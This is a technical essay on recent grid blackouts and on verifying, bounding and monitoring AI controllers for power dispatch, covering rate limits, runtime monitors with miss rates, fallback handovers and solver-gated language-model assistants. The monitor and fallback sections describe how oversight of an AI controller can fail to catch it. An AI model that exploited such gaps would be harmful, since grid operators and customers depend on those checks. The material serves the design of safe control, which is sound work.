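| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
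| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

Most of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules allowed. The reactive power *Q* that such a plant absorbs depends on its output *P* and not on the voltage:

$$Q=\kappa P$$

In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) put κ at about 0.2 for a power factor of 0.98. The 500 MW reduction therefore removed about 100 Mvar of absorption as voltage was rising. The Granada trip removed another 165 Mvar. Automatic relays later disconnected customers to stop the fall in frequency, as designed, but the reduced load on the lines made the voltage rise again.

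The panel found no single cause. Several conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain also let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect.

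### Was the grid N-1 secure?

All of the operators' coordination calculations on the morning of the blackout showed the system to be N-1 secure, according to the trade publication Digital Substation's report of the panel's findings. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish operator, cites the same finding in its defence and describes the wrongful disconnections as at least an "N-9".

Red Eléctrica's earlier report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), counted as far as N-12, including the two oscillations and the failure of conventional plants to absorb enough reactive power. This count is misleading because it suggests a dozen independent failures, when most of the later trips happened because earlier ones had raised the voltage. The Granada transformer trip was a single loss of 355 MW, and the next plants tripped 19 seconds later. Voltage was already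 rising for other reasons, so that loss might not have caused what followed by itself, but a grid in this condition was not secure in the ordinary sense of the word.

Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, cites Spanish planning and connection rules under which the grid must withstand the loss of 3,000 MW after a severe short circuit, and notes that it collapsed after losing about 1,635 MW. In his simulations, at one substation near Seville, the grid could lose only 1,268 MW of renewable generation before voltage became uncontrollable. If the power stations that ran two days later had been running, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia, the limit would have been 2,758 MW. Endesa and Iberdrola, which own conventional power stations of the kind that the panel criticised, commissioned this analysis. Their interests conflict with Red Eléctrica's, and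 neither side's account should settle the matter.

Simulations have reproduced only part of the collapse. According to Albustami and Taha, voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models accounted for only 3 to 4 kV of that. Other simulations for the panel indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This is consistent with the physics, but any exact figure for the reserve needed would be doubtful because the static models left at least 12 kV of the rise unexplained.

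Albustami and Taha also recreated the mechanism on a synthetic grid of 2,000 buses. In 57 simulations of a mildly stressed grid, some plants tripped but the affected area never separated from its neighbours. They then made the grid more like Spain's, with fewer conventional machines running, more plants at fixed power factor, weaker links to its neighbours and a surplus of reactive power. In this grid, reducing renewable output by 708 MW over 48 seconds led to a collapse. The area separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds after the first plant tripped. When the same renewable plants controlled voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, none tripped.

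### What the Spanish rules would have let an AI do

A controller verified against the rules in force could have done almost everything the operators did, including reconnecting lines, cutting exports and switching off shunt reactors while voltage was low. At 12:30 all voltages on the 400 kV network were within the operator's limits of 375 to 435 kV, so a proof that the limits would be met at that moment would have been correct.

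Lowering the limit to 420 kV, as the panel recommends, would have restored some margin but would not have flagged the first trip, because the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was at only 417.9 kV. The relay that tripped was on the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed ratio produced a proportionally higher voltage. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces from the panel's report the thresholds that European operators use to classify incidents. An excursion must last more than 30 seconds to count as a violation, and Spain's voltage exceeded 1.1 pu for 16 seconds.

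An AI might have done better within the same rules by connecting the remaining reactors sooner. The panel recommends automating this job and found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa, warns that rapid switching can outpace security software that typically runs every five or ten minutes. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. A controller that switches faster than people do would need a check before each action, against a specification that includes the danger.

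Albustami and Taha propose such a specification. For every plant *i* and every event *k* on a list, the voltage at the plant's own relay must stay below its trip setting:

$$\max_{0\le t\le T}V_i^k(t)<V_i^{\text{trip}}$$

*T* is the time window in which the relay could act. The list includes rapid output changes and line switching as well as outages. On the stressed 2,000-bus grid, their program screened 74 events in 220 seconds on one processor core. In simulation, 33 of these events caused further trips. The program flagged all 33, along with 11 harmless ones, and none of the plants it certified as safe tripped. It also flagged the reduction in output that started the collapse.

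The method depends on data that operators often lack. On four other test grids, the program certified 110 of 185 events as safe when it had voltage measurements from inside each plant. When it had measurements only from the transmission network, 98% of plants lacked enough data for a conclusion, and it could certify no events. An uncertainty of just 0.01 pu in the relay settings also removed nearly all the certificates on three of the grids. In Spain, many settings differed from what the rules required, and the operator could not observe rooftop solar. The specification would have helped only after someone had collected the settings and installed the meters.

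North Macedonia has had this problem too. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout there.

### Early suspicions and later findings

Dalrymple's article on preventing blackouts with AI cited early suspicions about the Iberian blackout because the panel investigating it had only just begun work. The public argument was then largely about energy policy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) recall doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. Others suspected a cyberattack or a lack of inertia.

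The panel's findings support none of these as a simple explanation. The Sun (Malaysia) quotes the chair of ENTSO-E's board as saying that no sign of a cyberattack was found. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, cites the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Renewable plants did contribute, mainly because of how they were set up to handle reactive power. They can control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to.

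One part of Dalrymple's proposal, the continuous check of the running grid against its model, fits these findings well. Red Eléctrica assessed the reactive power of conventional plants only afterwards, from 12 samples an hour. A live comparison could have shown that some plants were absorbing less reactive power than they should. But it would not have provided a quick remedy. The additional gas-fired plant that Red Eléctrica requested after the oscillations to help control voltage needed an hour and a half to start.

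### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The British case was a shortage of generation. Lightning struck a transmission line at 4:52 pm, and protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. Such strikes are common and should cause little trouble. This time, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, three groups of generators were lost:

| Source | Loss | Expected after a strike? |
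|---|---|---|
| Small generators on local networks | About 500 MW | Yes |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | No |
| Little Barford gas-fired power station | 641 MW | No |

The lost generation totalled about 1,878 MW. National Grid ESO, which then ran the British grid, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, the amount the security standard required to cover the loss of the biggest single generator (National Grid ESO, 2020). Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains that frequency fell so fast that more small generators disconnected. Within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, relays cut off 1.1 million customers, about 5% of demand, and the rest of the grid kept running.

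An AI verified against this rule could have held exactly 1,000 MW, and one rewarded for saving money would have had no incentive to hold more. Extending the rule to count everything that a lightning strike is expected to disconnect would have made no difference, because the expected loss was only the 500 MW of small generators, well within the reserve. Even a rule that added this 500 MW to the loss of the biggest generator would have required only about 1,500 MW, which was still too little.

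The N-1 rule failed in Britain's August 2019 blackout because two large plants did not stay connected through an ordinary fault. Smeeton's *Comment on National Grid power cut report* quotes an energy analyst who attributes the Hornsea loss to an unanticipated effect in its control system and the Little Barford loss to two separate faults. According to Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*, the two generating companies agreed to pay £4.5 million each. A larger reserve could have covered the loss, at a cost. Testing the plants' controls and changing the settings of small generators would have dealt with the cause. Britain's later probabilistic frequency policy lets operators decide which combined losses are worth paying to cover.

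### Chile, 25 February 2025

A blackout in Chile affected 14 of the country's 16 regions and more than 90% of its population (pv magazine, 2025). At 3:15 pm, circuit breakers opened both circuits of a 500 kV line between Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar, north of Santiago, although the line had no fault.

Chile's grid code is also based on N-1, which covers the loss of one circuit but not both together. A verified AI could therefore have loaded the line as heavily as that rule allowed. Suppose each circuit can carry 1,000 MW and the other routes south have 400 MW to spare. If one circuit fails, the remaining circuit and the spare capacity can still carry up to 1,400 MW, but if both fail, only 400 MW can get through.

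The British standard treats the loss of both circuits as a single contingency. A similar rule in Chile would have covered the first event there, but it would have made electricity more expensive whenever the line was heavily loaded. It also might not have been enough, since the disturbance then spread through nearly the whole country. Peña reports in the Chilean press that the grid coordinator commissioned an academic inquiry into that spread, and that the regulator brought charges against the coordinator's board and eight electricity companies.

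### Failures that wait for a disturbance

A hidden failure is a defect in a protection system that has no effect until something else goes wrong. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) gives the example of a relay that should trip only when a large current flows in one direction. If its direction-sensing contact fails, the relay behaves normally while currents are normal, but it disconnects a healthy line when a nearby fault sends a large current the other way. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) cites an estimate that relay misoperation causes 70% of double outages.

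Hidden failures undermine the usual argument for N-1, which is that two independent failures are unlikely to occur together. Take a hypothetical grid with 100 line faults a year. If faults are independent, a second one follows within 15 minutes about once every three and a half years. Now suppose that each fault tests ten nearby relays and that one relay in a thousand has a hidden defect. The chance of a wrong trip after any fault is

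$$1-(1-0.001)^{10}\approx 1\%$$

so the grid has about one double outage a year. The second outage is also close to the first, where it does the most harm.

The Iberian protection settings and the control fault at Hornsea fit this description, at least loosely. Both existed beforehand and had an effect only when voltage changed. In the Chilean event, by contrast, the breakers opened without any disturbance to trigger them. A verifier can include wrong trips in its list of contingencies, as Albustami and Taha's method does for overvoltage relays. It cannot check every combination of failures, so the list must be based on knowledge of which failures cause others.

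### Why some blackouts grow so large

The simplest model of a cascade treats it like an epidemic. Each failure causes λ further failures on average, and each of those does the same. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model of overloaded lines that leads to this process when the number of lines is large. If a cascade starts with one failure and the number of direct successors follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of *n* failures in total is

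$$P(n)=\frac{(\lambda n)^{n-1}e^{-\lambda n}}{n!}$$

| λ | Average number of failures | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 1 | No finite average | 8% |

The value of λ rises as lines run closer to their limits, since each has less room for power from a failed neighbour. At the critical value of 1, the distribution has a heavy tail, which means that the probability of a very large cascade falls slowly with size. One form of heavy tail is a power law:

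$$\Pr(\text{size}>x)\propto x^{-\alpha}$$

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* finds a power-law exponent α close to 1 in North American records, so a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Under a power law with α = 1 that starts at 100 MW, one blackout in ten would exceed 1,000 MW, compared with about one in 22,000 under an exponential distribution with an average of 100 MW.

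The exponent α is uncertain because large blackouts are rare. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites North American values equivalent to α between 0.3 and 1.0, and European values of about 0.7 for energy and 1.1 for power. An α of 1 or less implies an infinite average size, which is impossible on a finite grid, so the power law must stop holding above some size. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart note in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) that methods focused on the largest events suggest a finite average.

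Another proposed explanation for the heavy tail in blackout sizes is that it comes from city populations, which also follow a power law. When a cascade splits a grid into islands, the blackout is about as large as the biggest city that loses its supply. On this account, a grid can have a heavy tail without running near a critical loading.

The difference matters for AI dispatch because a learned optimizer saves money partly by using spare capacity that a cautious operator would leave idle. If critical loading produces the large blackouts, an optimizer could respect every N-1 limit and still make them more likely by raising λ for failures that N-1 does not cover. If city sizes explain them instead, running closer to the limits could still make blackouts more frequent but would not change their relative sizes much. A specification could guard against the first possibility by limiting how far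 an outage may spread in simulation, including outages that N-1 does not cover. That limit would depend on a cascade model, and the panel's static models could not reproduce most of the voltage rise in Spain.

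## Can the grid be engineered to stay within what the model covers?

A verifier can cover unexpected behaviour by using a wider model, but securing a grid against everything in a wide model is expensive. The alternative is to change the grid. If every solar plant has to stay connected through a short voltage dip, the model no longer has to include all of them disconnecting at once. Engineers already limit grid behaviour through connection codes, reserves and automatic protection, and they could limit an AI controller similarly.

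### Ride-through rules

A connection code is the set of technical rules that equipment must meet to connect to a grid. Its ride-through rules specify how long a plant must stay connected and keep operating when voltage or frequency is abnormal. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* gives this voltage-time curve for large solar and battery plants:

| Voltage on the grid side of the plant's main transformer | Minimum time connected |
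|---|---|
| Above 1.20 pu | None |
| 1.10 to 1.20 pu | 1 second |
| 1.05 to 1.10 pu | 30 minutes |
| 0.90 to 1.05 pu | Indefinitely |
| 0.70 to 0.90 pu | 6 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.70 pu | 3 seconds |
| 0.25 to 0.50 pu | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 0.25 pu | 0.32 seconds |

Once voltage returns to the normal range, the plant generally has one second to restore its output. The standard also forbids the plant from tripping when its phase-locked loop loses synchronism, which was the largest cause of the 2021 losses near Odessa.

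Breakers cleared the Odessa fault in a twentieth of a second. If every plant obeyed these rules, a verifier could assume that solar output returns about a second after such a fault. On the hypothetical 50 Hz grid with 150 GVA·s of stored energy, losing 1.2 GW for one second lowers frequency by about 0.2 Hz. If that power never returned and the grid had no batteries, load shedding would begin in about seven seconds.

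The curve would not have covered everything in the recent incidents. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, and the curve requires plants to stay connected for only one second above that level, although keeping them connected at lower overvoltages might have stopped the cascade earlier. The standard also allows a plant to trip after more than four voltage excursions in ten seconds. The six faults in Virginia in July 2024 were too far apart to reach that count, so a solar plant under this standard would have had to stay connected through all of them, but the data centres had no such obligation.

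The European Commission's draft *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (July 2026) extends overvoltage ride-through requirements to small units such as rooftop solar, partly in response to the Iberian blackout. It also lets protection against damage to a plant take precedence over the code's other requirements. That is reasonable for the plant's owner, but a verifier can't assume that plants will always ride through a disturbance.

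### Grid-forming inverters

Most installed inverters are grid-following, which means that they track the grid's voltage angle and adjust their current to match. A grid-forming inverter holds its own voltage steady, much as a rotating generator does, so its current changes at once when the grid's voltage shifts. ENTSO-E's *Grid forming capability of power park modules* (2025) represents it as a voltage source behind a reactance *x*. If the grid's voltage angle jumps by γ, the size of the change in current, as a fraction of the rated value, is about

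$$\Delta i\approx\frac{\sin(\delta+\gamma)-\sin\delta}{x}$$

where δ is the angle across the reactance before the jump. With *x* = 0.35 pu and a jump of 5°, the current changes by about a quarter of its rated value. To pass the proposed test, an inverter must deliver at least half the calculated change within 10 milliseconds.

The requirement applies only within the plant's current and energy limits. A plant running at 90% of its current limit has room for less than half of that extra current. A verifier can therefore count only on spare capacity, which owners have to provide by building larger inverters and batteries or by running below full output.

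ENTSO-E recommends judging a plant's compliance by its behaviour in tests and simulations, without inspecting how its control software works. One criterion is that the plant can control voltage and frequency after the last conventional generator disconnects. But a plant that passes the angle-jump test is assumed to meet this criterion, so it could qualify without ever having run alone.

### How well do plants keep these promises?

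In North America, compliance with the ride-through standard became due for large plants on 1 October 2026. Owners must keep simulations or protection settings as evidence of a plant's design, and recordings of real disturbances as evidence of its performance. Disconnecting when the plant shouldn't is a severe violation, while a design that falls short is a lower-severity one. Enforcement staff may be lenient about late design work because too few manufacturers and vendors are available to do it, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

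Some older plants cannot comply without new hardware. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) exempts them from the requirements they cannot meet until the existing hardware is replaced, which may never happen. FERC also ordered NERC to assess how the exemptions affect reliability, but the assessment is not currently due until 2029. Verifiers can still account for exempt plants, because owners must document each limitation and send it to grid operators, who can add the plant to their contingency lists.

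Undocumented failures are harder to handle. NERC (2023) found that about 5,200 MW of inverter-based plants had protection settings that could trip them in conditions where they should not trip under an older standard. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) counts more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in major events since 2016, and NERC's studies could not reproduce the plants' behavior. It also warns that a firmware update can reset a plant's controls to factory defaults, so a plant that passed its tests may later stop complying without anyone noticing.

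Spain had the same problem with conventional plants. Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that it always assumed in its daily security calculations that plants met their obligations, and the expert panel later found that several had not. A proof can include the same assumption, but someone then has to keep checking that it is true.

### Spare capacity and separation

Other measures limit the damage when equipment does not behave as promised.

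| Measure | What it absorbs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Any loss of supply up to its size, whatever the cause | A freeze or fuel shortage that also disables the reserve plants |
| Automatic load shedding | A larger shortage | A very fast fall in frequency, or a voltage problem |
| Remedial action scheme | One outage named in advance | Any other outage, or a defect in the scheme |
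| Planned islanding | Trouble outside the island | A shortage inside it |

Reserve and load shedding are useful against unmodelled events because they respond to the shortage itself, whatever its cause. A reserve plant that starts when frequency drops works equally well after a lightning strike or a software fault. But customers pay for these margins all year, which is why NESO's proposed cut in Britain's minimum stored energy would save so much.

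Load shedding costs little until it is used. At the value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour given earlier, disconnecting 1,000 MW of customers for half an hour costs them $5 million. Load shedding can also worsen a different problem, as it did in Spain by raising the voltage further. Where rooftop panels are exporting power, disconnecting a neighbourhood also removes their generation. The panel's final report recommends adaptive load shedding, according to pv magazine.

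A remedial action scheme is an automatic response that engineers arm in advance for a particular outage. In the second three-bus grid, such a scheme could let bus 1 supply all 150 MW for $3,000 an hour, $2,100 less than the preventive dispatch. If line 1–3 failed, the scheme would immediately cut bus 1's output by 40 MW and disconnect 40 MW of demand at bus 3 from customers who had agreed to this. Line 1–2 would then carry 110 MW, its emergency rating, and the generator at bus 2 would have 15 minutes to reduce that flow.

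If the scheme failed to act, line 1–2 would carry 150 MW and probably trip, blacking out bus 3. A false signal would disconnect 40 MW of customers unnecessarily. The proof of security therefore has to include the scheme's sensors, communications and breakers, all of which can have hidden defects. NERC has a separate standard for maintaining and testing these schemes.

In planned islanding, engineers decide in advance where to split a grid so that each part has enough generation to keep running. A microgrid is a small network, for example on a campus, designed to disconnect and run on its own in this way. However, an island can't use its neighbours' reserve. If ten separate grids each have a largest power station of 500 MW, they need 5,000 MW of reserve in total, because each grid must cover the loss of its own largest station. If the grids are connected with enough line capacity between them,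 they need only 500 MW to cover the loss of any one of those stations.

### Limits and monitors for the AI

The simplest restriction on an AI controller is a fixed bound on each set point and on how fast it can change. If the AI requests an output *p̂*, the equipment receives

$$p_t=\min\big(p^{\max},\ p_{t-1}+r,\ \max(p^{\min},\ p_{t-1}-r,\ \hat p_t)\big)$$

where *r* is the largest permitted change per step. In the first three-bus grid with 90 MW of demand, moving 3 MW of generation from B to A adds 1 MW to the direct line. If *r* is 3 MW per five-minute step and a monitor raises an alarm at 48 MW, operators have ten minutes before the line reaches its 50 MW limit, however badly the AI behaves. This holds only while demand and the network stay the same.

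A tight rate limit also stops the AI from correcting a real emergency. The corrective dispatch in the second three-bus grid requires a change of 10 MW every five minutes. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) addresses this conflict for radio networks by requiring the fallback controller to have more authority than the AI, since otherwise the fallback cannot undo what the AI did. On a grid, the fallback could have a looser rate limit than the AI.

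A monitor also has to detect when the grid has left the verified input domain. The range check described earlier misses an out-of-service line if every load is still within range, so the monitor should also check breaker positions and compare predicted flows with measured ones. Ammann's plans for Safeguarded AI include this kind of check, which tests whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model.

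Some monitors rely on the AI's own uncertainty. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), an agent hands over to a conventional optimiser when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold is based on cases kept out of training in which the agent performed much worse than a reference policy. If the designer tolerates a 5% miss rate, about 5% of those cases would not trigger a handover. The miss rate could be higher in conditions unlike those cases.

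Deploying the AI can itself cause such a change. Manoharan (2026) points out in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* that a learned controller moves the grid away from the operating points that past operators chose. Historical data then become a poor guide, as they do when bidders react to a new dispatch rule. The paper's method audits a sample of the new operating points with full verification. As an illustration, if 300 randomly chosen operating points all pass, the true failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This supports a statistical claim about the period sampled, but not a guarantee for each action.

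### A handover in a microgrid

A grid can be within every limit and already be in a state from which no fallback can keep it safe, as with the earlier generator whose rotor was at a safe angle but moving too fast. The handover to the fallback therefore has to happen while the grid is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculate when to switch. A neural network controls the voltage of a solar inverter, and the fallback is a droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to reactive power. They use a barrier certificate, *h*, which is positive only in states that the droop controller can provably keep safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a decision module predicts the value of *h* one step ahead if the neural network's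 action *u* goes through. It switches to the droop controller if

$$\hat h(x,u)-\lambda(u)\le 0$$

where λ is the largest possible error in the prediction, according to the model. It also switches if the state could leave the range that the model covers.

The test of the switch used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The limit was 0.4944 kilovolts, 3% above nominal. Over 100 simulated runs, the droop controller took over at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. Switching this late is useful because the neural network is faster. It normally brought voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the droop controller.

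For the modelled microgrid, the fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over. The proof uses a simplified model, but in this configuration the model's voltages differed from those in a more detailed simulator by at most 0.08%, which is less than the 0.46% margin at handover. However, the method does not cover a battery that switches between charging and discharging. It also assumes that the microgrid starts in the recoverable region, and a short circuit could push it out of that region between two checks.

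### A handover in dispatch

The time available matters more in dispatch. Suppose an AI has chosen the corrective dispatch for the second three-bus grid, with 110 MW from bus 1 and 40 MW from bus 2. Line 1–3 fails, leaving line 1–2 carrying 110 MW, which it can do for 15 minutes before its flow must be down to 80 MW. The monitor detects the outage, but the conventional program needs five minutes to take over, and the generators' output stays the same in the meantime.

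At handover, every flow is still within its emergency limit. But if the generator at bus 2 can add only 2 MW a minute, it will have added just 20 MW after ten minutes, and line 1–2 will still be carrying 90 MW when its emergency rating expires. Even though the fallback can find the right dispatch, it can't reach it in time without disconnecting customers.

To prevent this, the AI has to leave room for the handover delay. If bus 1 produces no more than 100 MW, the remaining ten minutes are enough to bring line 1–2 down to 80 MW. The dispatch then costs $4,500 an hour instead of $4,200, so allowing for the five-minute delay costs $300 an hour.

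Proposed fallbacks for grids do not always account for the state they inherit from the AI. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) checks an AI's action against line limits, then simulates whether frequency would fall far enough to trigger load shedding. If either check fails, conventional generation control takes over, which the paper describes as limiting worst-case performance to current industry standards. But the published procedure does not run the conventional action through the same checks. The AI may also have used up the reserve that conventional control depends on, which a one-step shield like Malik's would also miss.

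*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes falling back to an ordinary N-1 dispatch and rotating power cuts among customers, which allows for cases where no dispatch can serve everyone. The distribution-network agent's fallback is weaker in another respect because it solves a convex relaxation of the power flow equations, so its answer needs an AC power flow check before anyone relies on it as the safe option.

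### Which grid comes closest to a closed system?

| | Islanded microgrid | Distribution feeder | Continental grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Often a single owner | A network company and its customers | Thousands of companies and millions of households |
| Electrical influence from outside | None | Frequency, and voltage at the substation | Little, mostly through direct-current links |
| Can engineers test all the important equipment? | Usually | Only the larger devices | No |
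| Typical surprise | Loss of a large share of supply | An upstream fault or switching action | Many similar devices failing together |

A microgrid is the best candidate for staying within what the model covers. The largest microgrid Damare and colleagues studied had three power sources, few enough to model individually. A microgrid's owner can also refuse untested firmware updates. But each source supplies a large share of the demand, so the owner must pay for a lot of spare capacity, and the fuel still comes from outside the microgrid.

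A feeder is harder to close because the transmission grid sets its frequency and strongly affects its voltage. A verifier can treat both as inputs within agreed ranges, but the guarantee lapses when either leaves its range. The continental grid is also hard to close, even though it has almost no electrical neighbours, because it contains too many devices and owners for anyone to know how all of them will behave.

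Grid engineering already does much of what a closed system needs. Operators require each power station to stay connected within stated limits instead of modelling its inner workings. They hold reserve in case a station fails, and use relays to contain the damage if the reserve is too small. The European Commission's draft even treats the network and its generators as one entity for engineering purposes. These measures were designed for conventional control, but they protect the grid in the same way whether a person or an AI chooses the dispatch.

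The main objection is that interconnection keeps introducing behaviour the rules don't cover. According to the same draft, a frequency change in one country immediately affects the others on the same grid, so a strict code in one country can't protect it from a neighbour's weak one. Old plants remain under old rules for decades, and a connection code cannot keep gas flowing in a freeze. The objection is convincing for a continental grid as a whole but weaker for particular electrical faults, where a ride-through rule can turn a permanent loss into a brief dip if plants comply.

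Dividing the grid into many closed systems would not fully solve the problem either. If 500 microgrids, each drawing 3 MW from the main grid, all islanded during the same voltage dip, the main grid would lose 1,500 MW of demand at once. The data centres in Virginia caused almost exactly this kind of loss in 2024.

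## What is AI doing in grid operation today, and what do the rules allow?

Grid companies use AI to forecast demand, check applications and decide which equipment to repair first. Little of this work sends a command to a generator or a circuit breaker. Neural networks that choose a dispatch or control voltage are still mostly confined to simulation.

### Four levels of authority

How an AI tool's mistakes reach the grid depends on the tool's authority. A forecast is one of the inputs that other software uses to calculate dispatch. A planning tool influences which plants and lines people build. A tool that advises operators affects the grid only if they follow its advice, while an automatic controller acts before anyone can intervene.

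| Authority | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Demand forecasts at US utilities | Live |
| Planning and paperwork | Checks on connection applications at PJM | Live |
| Planning and paperwork | Connection planning at ERCOT, with MIT | Joint project |
| Advice to operators | Real-time support tools under the US Genesis Mission | Funded |
| Automatic action | Cutting a British data centre's demand | Trial |

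US utilities already use AI to help forecast demand and plan maintenance (Wilden 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. By 2025 the British control room was using solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that builds machine-learning models. State Grid, which runs most of China's network, announced a large AI model for the power industry, Guangming, in December 2024. The announcement alone does not show whether the model influences dispatch.

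A forecast can weaken security if operators trust it too much. In the earlier reserve example, a standard deviation of 100 MW in the forecast error required 164 MW of reserve. If a new AI forecast appeared to cut the standard deviation to 80 MW, the operator could hold 132 MW. But if the true standard deviation were still 100 MW, the chance of running short would rise from 5% to about 9%.

PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, uses AI to review applications to connect new power plants, where a mistake can delay a project but can't overload a line. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes the tool, HyperQ, which PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry project. HyperQ checks, for example, whether a developer has shown a right to use the site, and it flags possible gaps for staff.

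Connection studies have more effect on security, because they determine whether the grid can support a new plant or a large new customer. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for this kind of planning. A neural network trained on DC results would learn to overestimate the size of data centre a site can support, as DC screening did on the synthetic Texas grid.

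The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science and energy. It funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). These are stated aims and not yet evidence of how well the tools work.

PJM has ruled out going further for now. Khan, its chief strategy officer, wrote on 19 October 2026 that PJM was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion was more important than ever. He lists other jobs that AI could do, including planning outages, assessing transformers' condition and training operators. He also suggests better coordination with gas suppliers, which would help in a freeze like the one in Texas, and checking how well plants follow their dispatch, which is close to what Spain lacked when its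 power stations absorbed too little reactive power.

Governors and automatic generation control have long acted on the grid without waiting for a person, but they follow fixed rules that an engineer can read. Of these examples, the National Grid trial described earlier, which cut a data centre's demand, comes closest to automatic action by newer software. That software controlled a customer's computers, not the grid's own equipment.

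### Reconstructing what an AI did

According to Wilden, utilities hesitate to use AI more widely because its outputs are uneven or because nobody can audit them. One expert in the article thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports similar concerns among New York regulators, who see new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities rely more on AI.

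Grid engineers learn from blackouts by reconstructing them, often second by second. If a neural network had been switching Spain's shunt reactors in April 2025, the investigators would have needed to know its inputs, the version of its weights, the action it proposed, the result of any safety check, and whether a person had overruled it.

A proof applies to one particular set of weights. Ammann points out that people who did not produce the proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in use. One solution would be to store a digital fingerprint of the weights with every logged action, so that an auditor could compare it with the fingerprint in the proof.

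### Language models that call a solver

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Nothing in that process enforces power balance or line limits, so the model can write a fluent report about a dispatch that is physically impossible. To prevent this, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an assistant report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it then passed an explicit check.

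Suppose an operator asks which outages would overload a line at noon tomorrow. The language model turns the question into structured inputs, chooses a suitable program and runs it. The program, such as a power flow solver, does all the arithmetic. A verification gate then compares the result with physical and operating limits. If the result fails, the assistant can change the setup and try again a fixed number of times, after which it has to report that it has no valid answer. In symbols,

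$$z_i=\mathcal T_{k_i}(h_i),\qquad y=\mathcal H(x,c,z)$$

At each step, the assistant passes the state of the task to a tool and receives an output. The language model then writes the answer from the request, any background documents and the tool outputs. The model could copy a number wrongly, so the gate also has to compare the figures in the answer with those in the tool outputs.

If asked for a cheap and secure dispatch for the second three-bus grid, a language model working alone might suggest 120 MW from bus 1 and 30 MW from bus 2. The total matches the 150 MW demand, but the gate's contingency check would reject this dispatch because losing line 1–3 would put 120 MW on a line rated for 80 MW.

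A subtler error is to set up the wrong problem. If the assistant leaves out the contingencies, the solver will return 150 MW from bus 1, which is the correct answer to the problem it was given, and a gate that checks only the intact grid will accept it. The gate therefore needs its own list of contingencies that the language model cannot edit.

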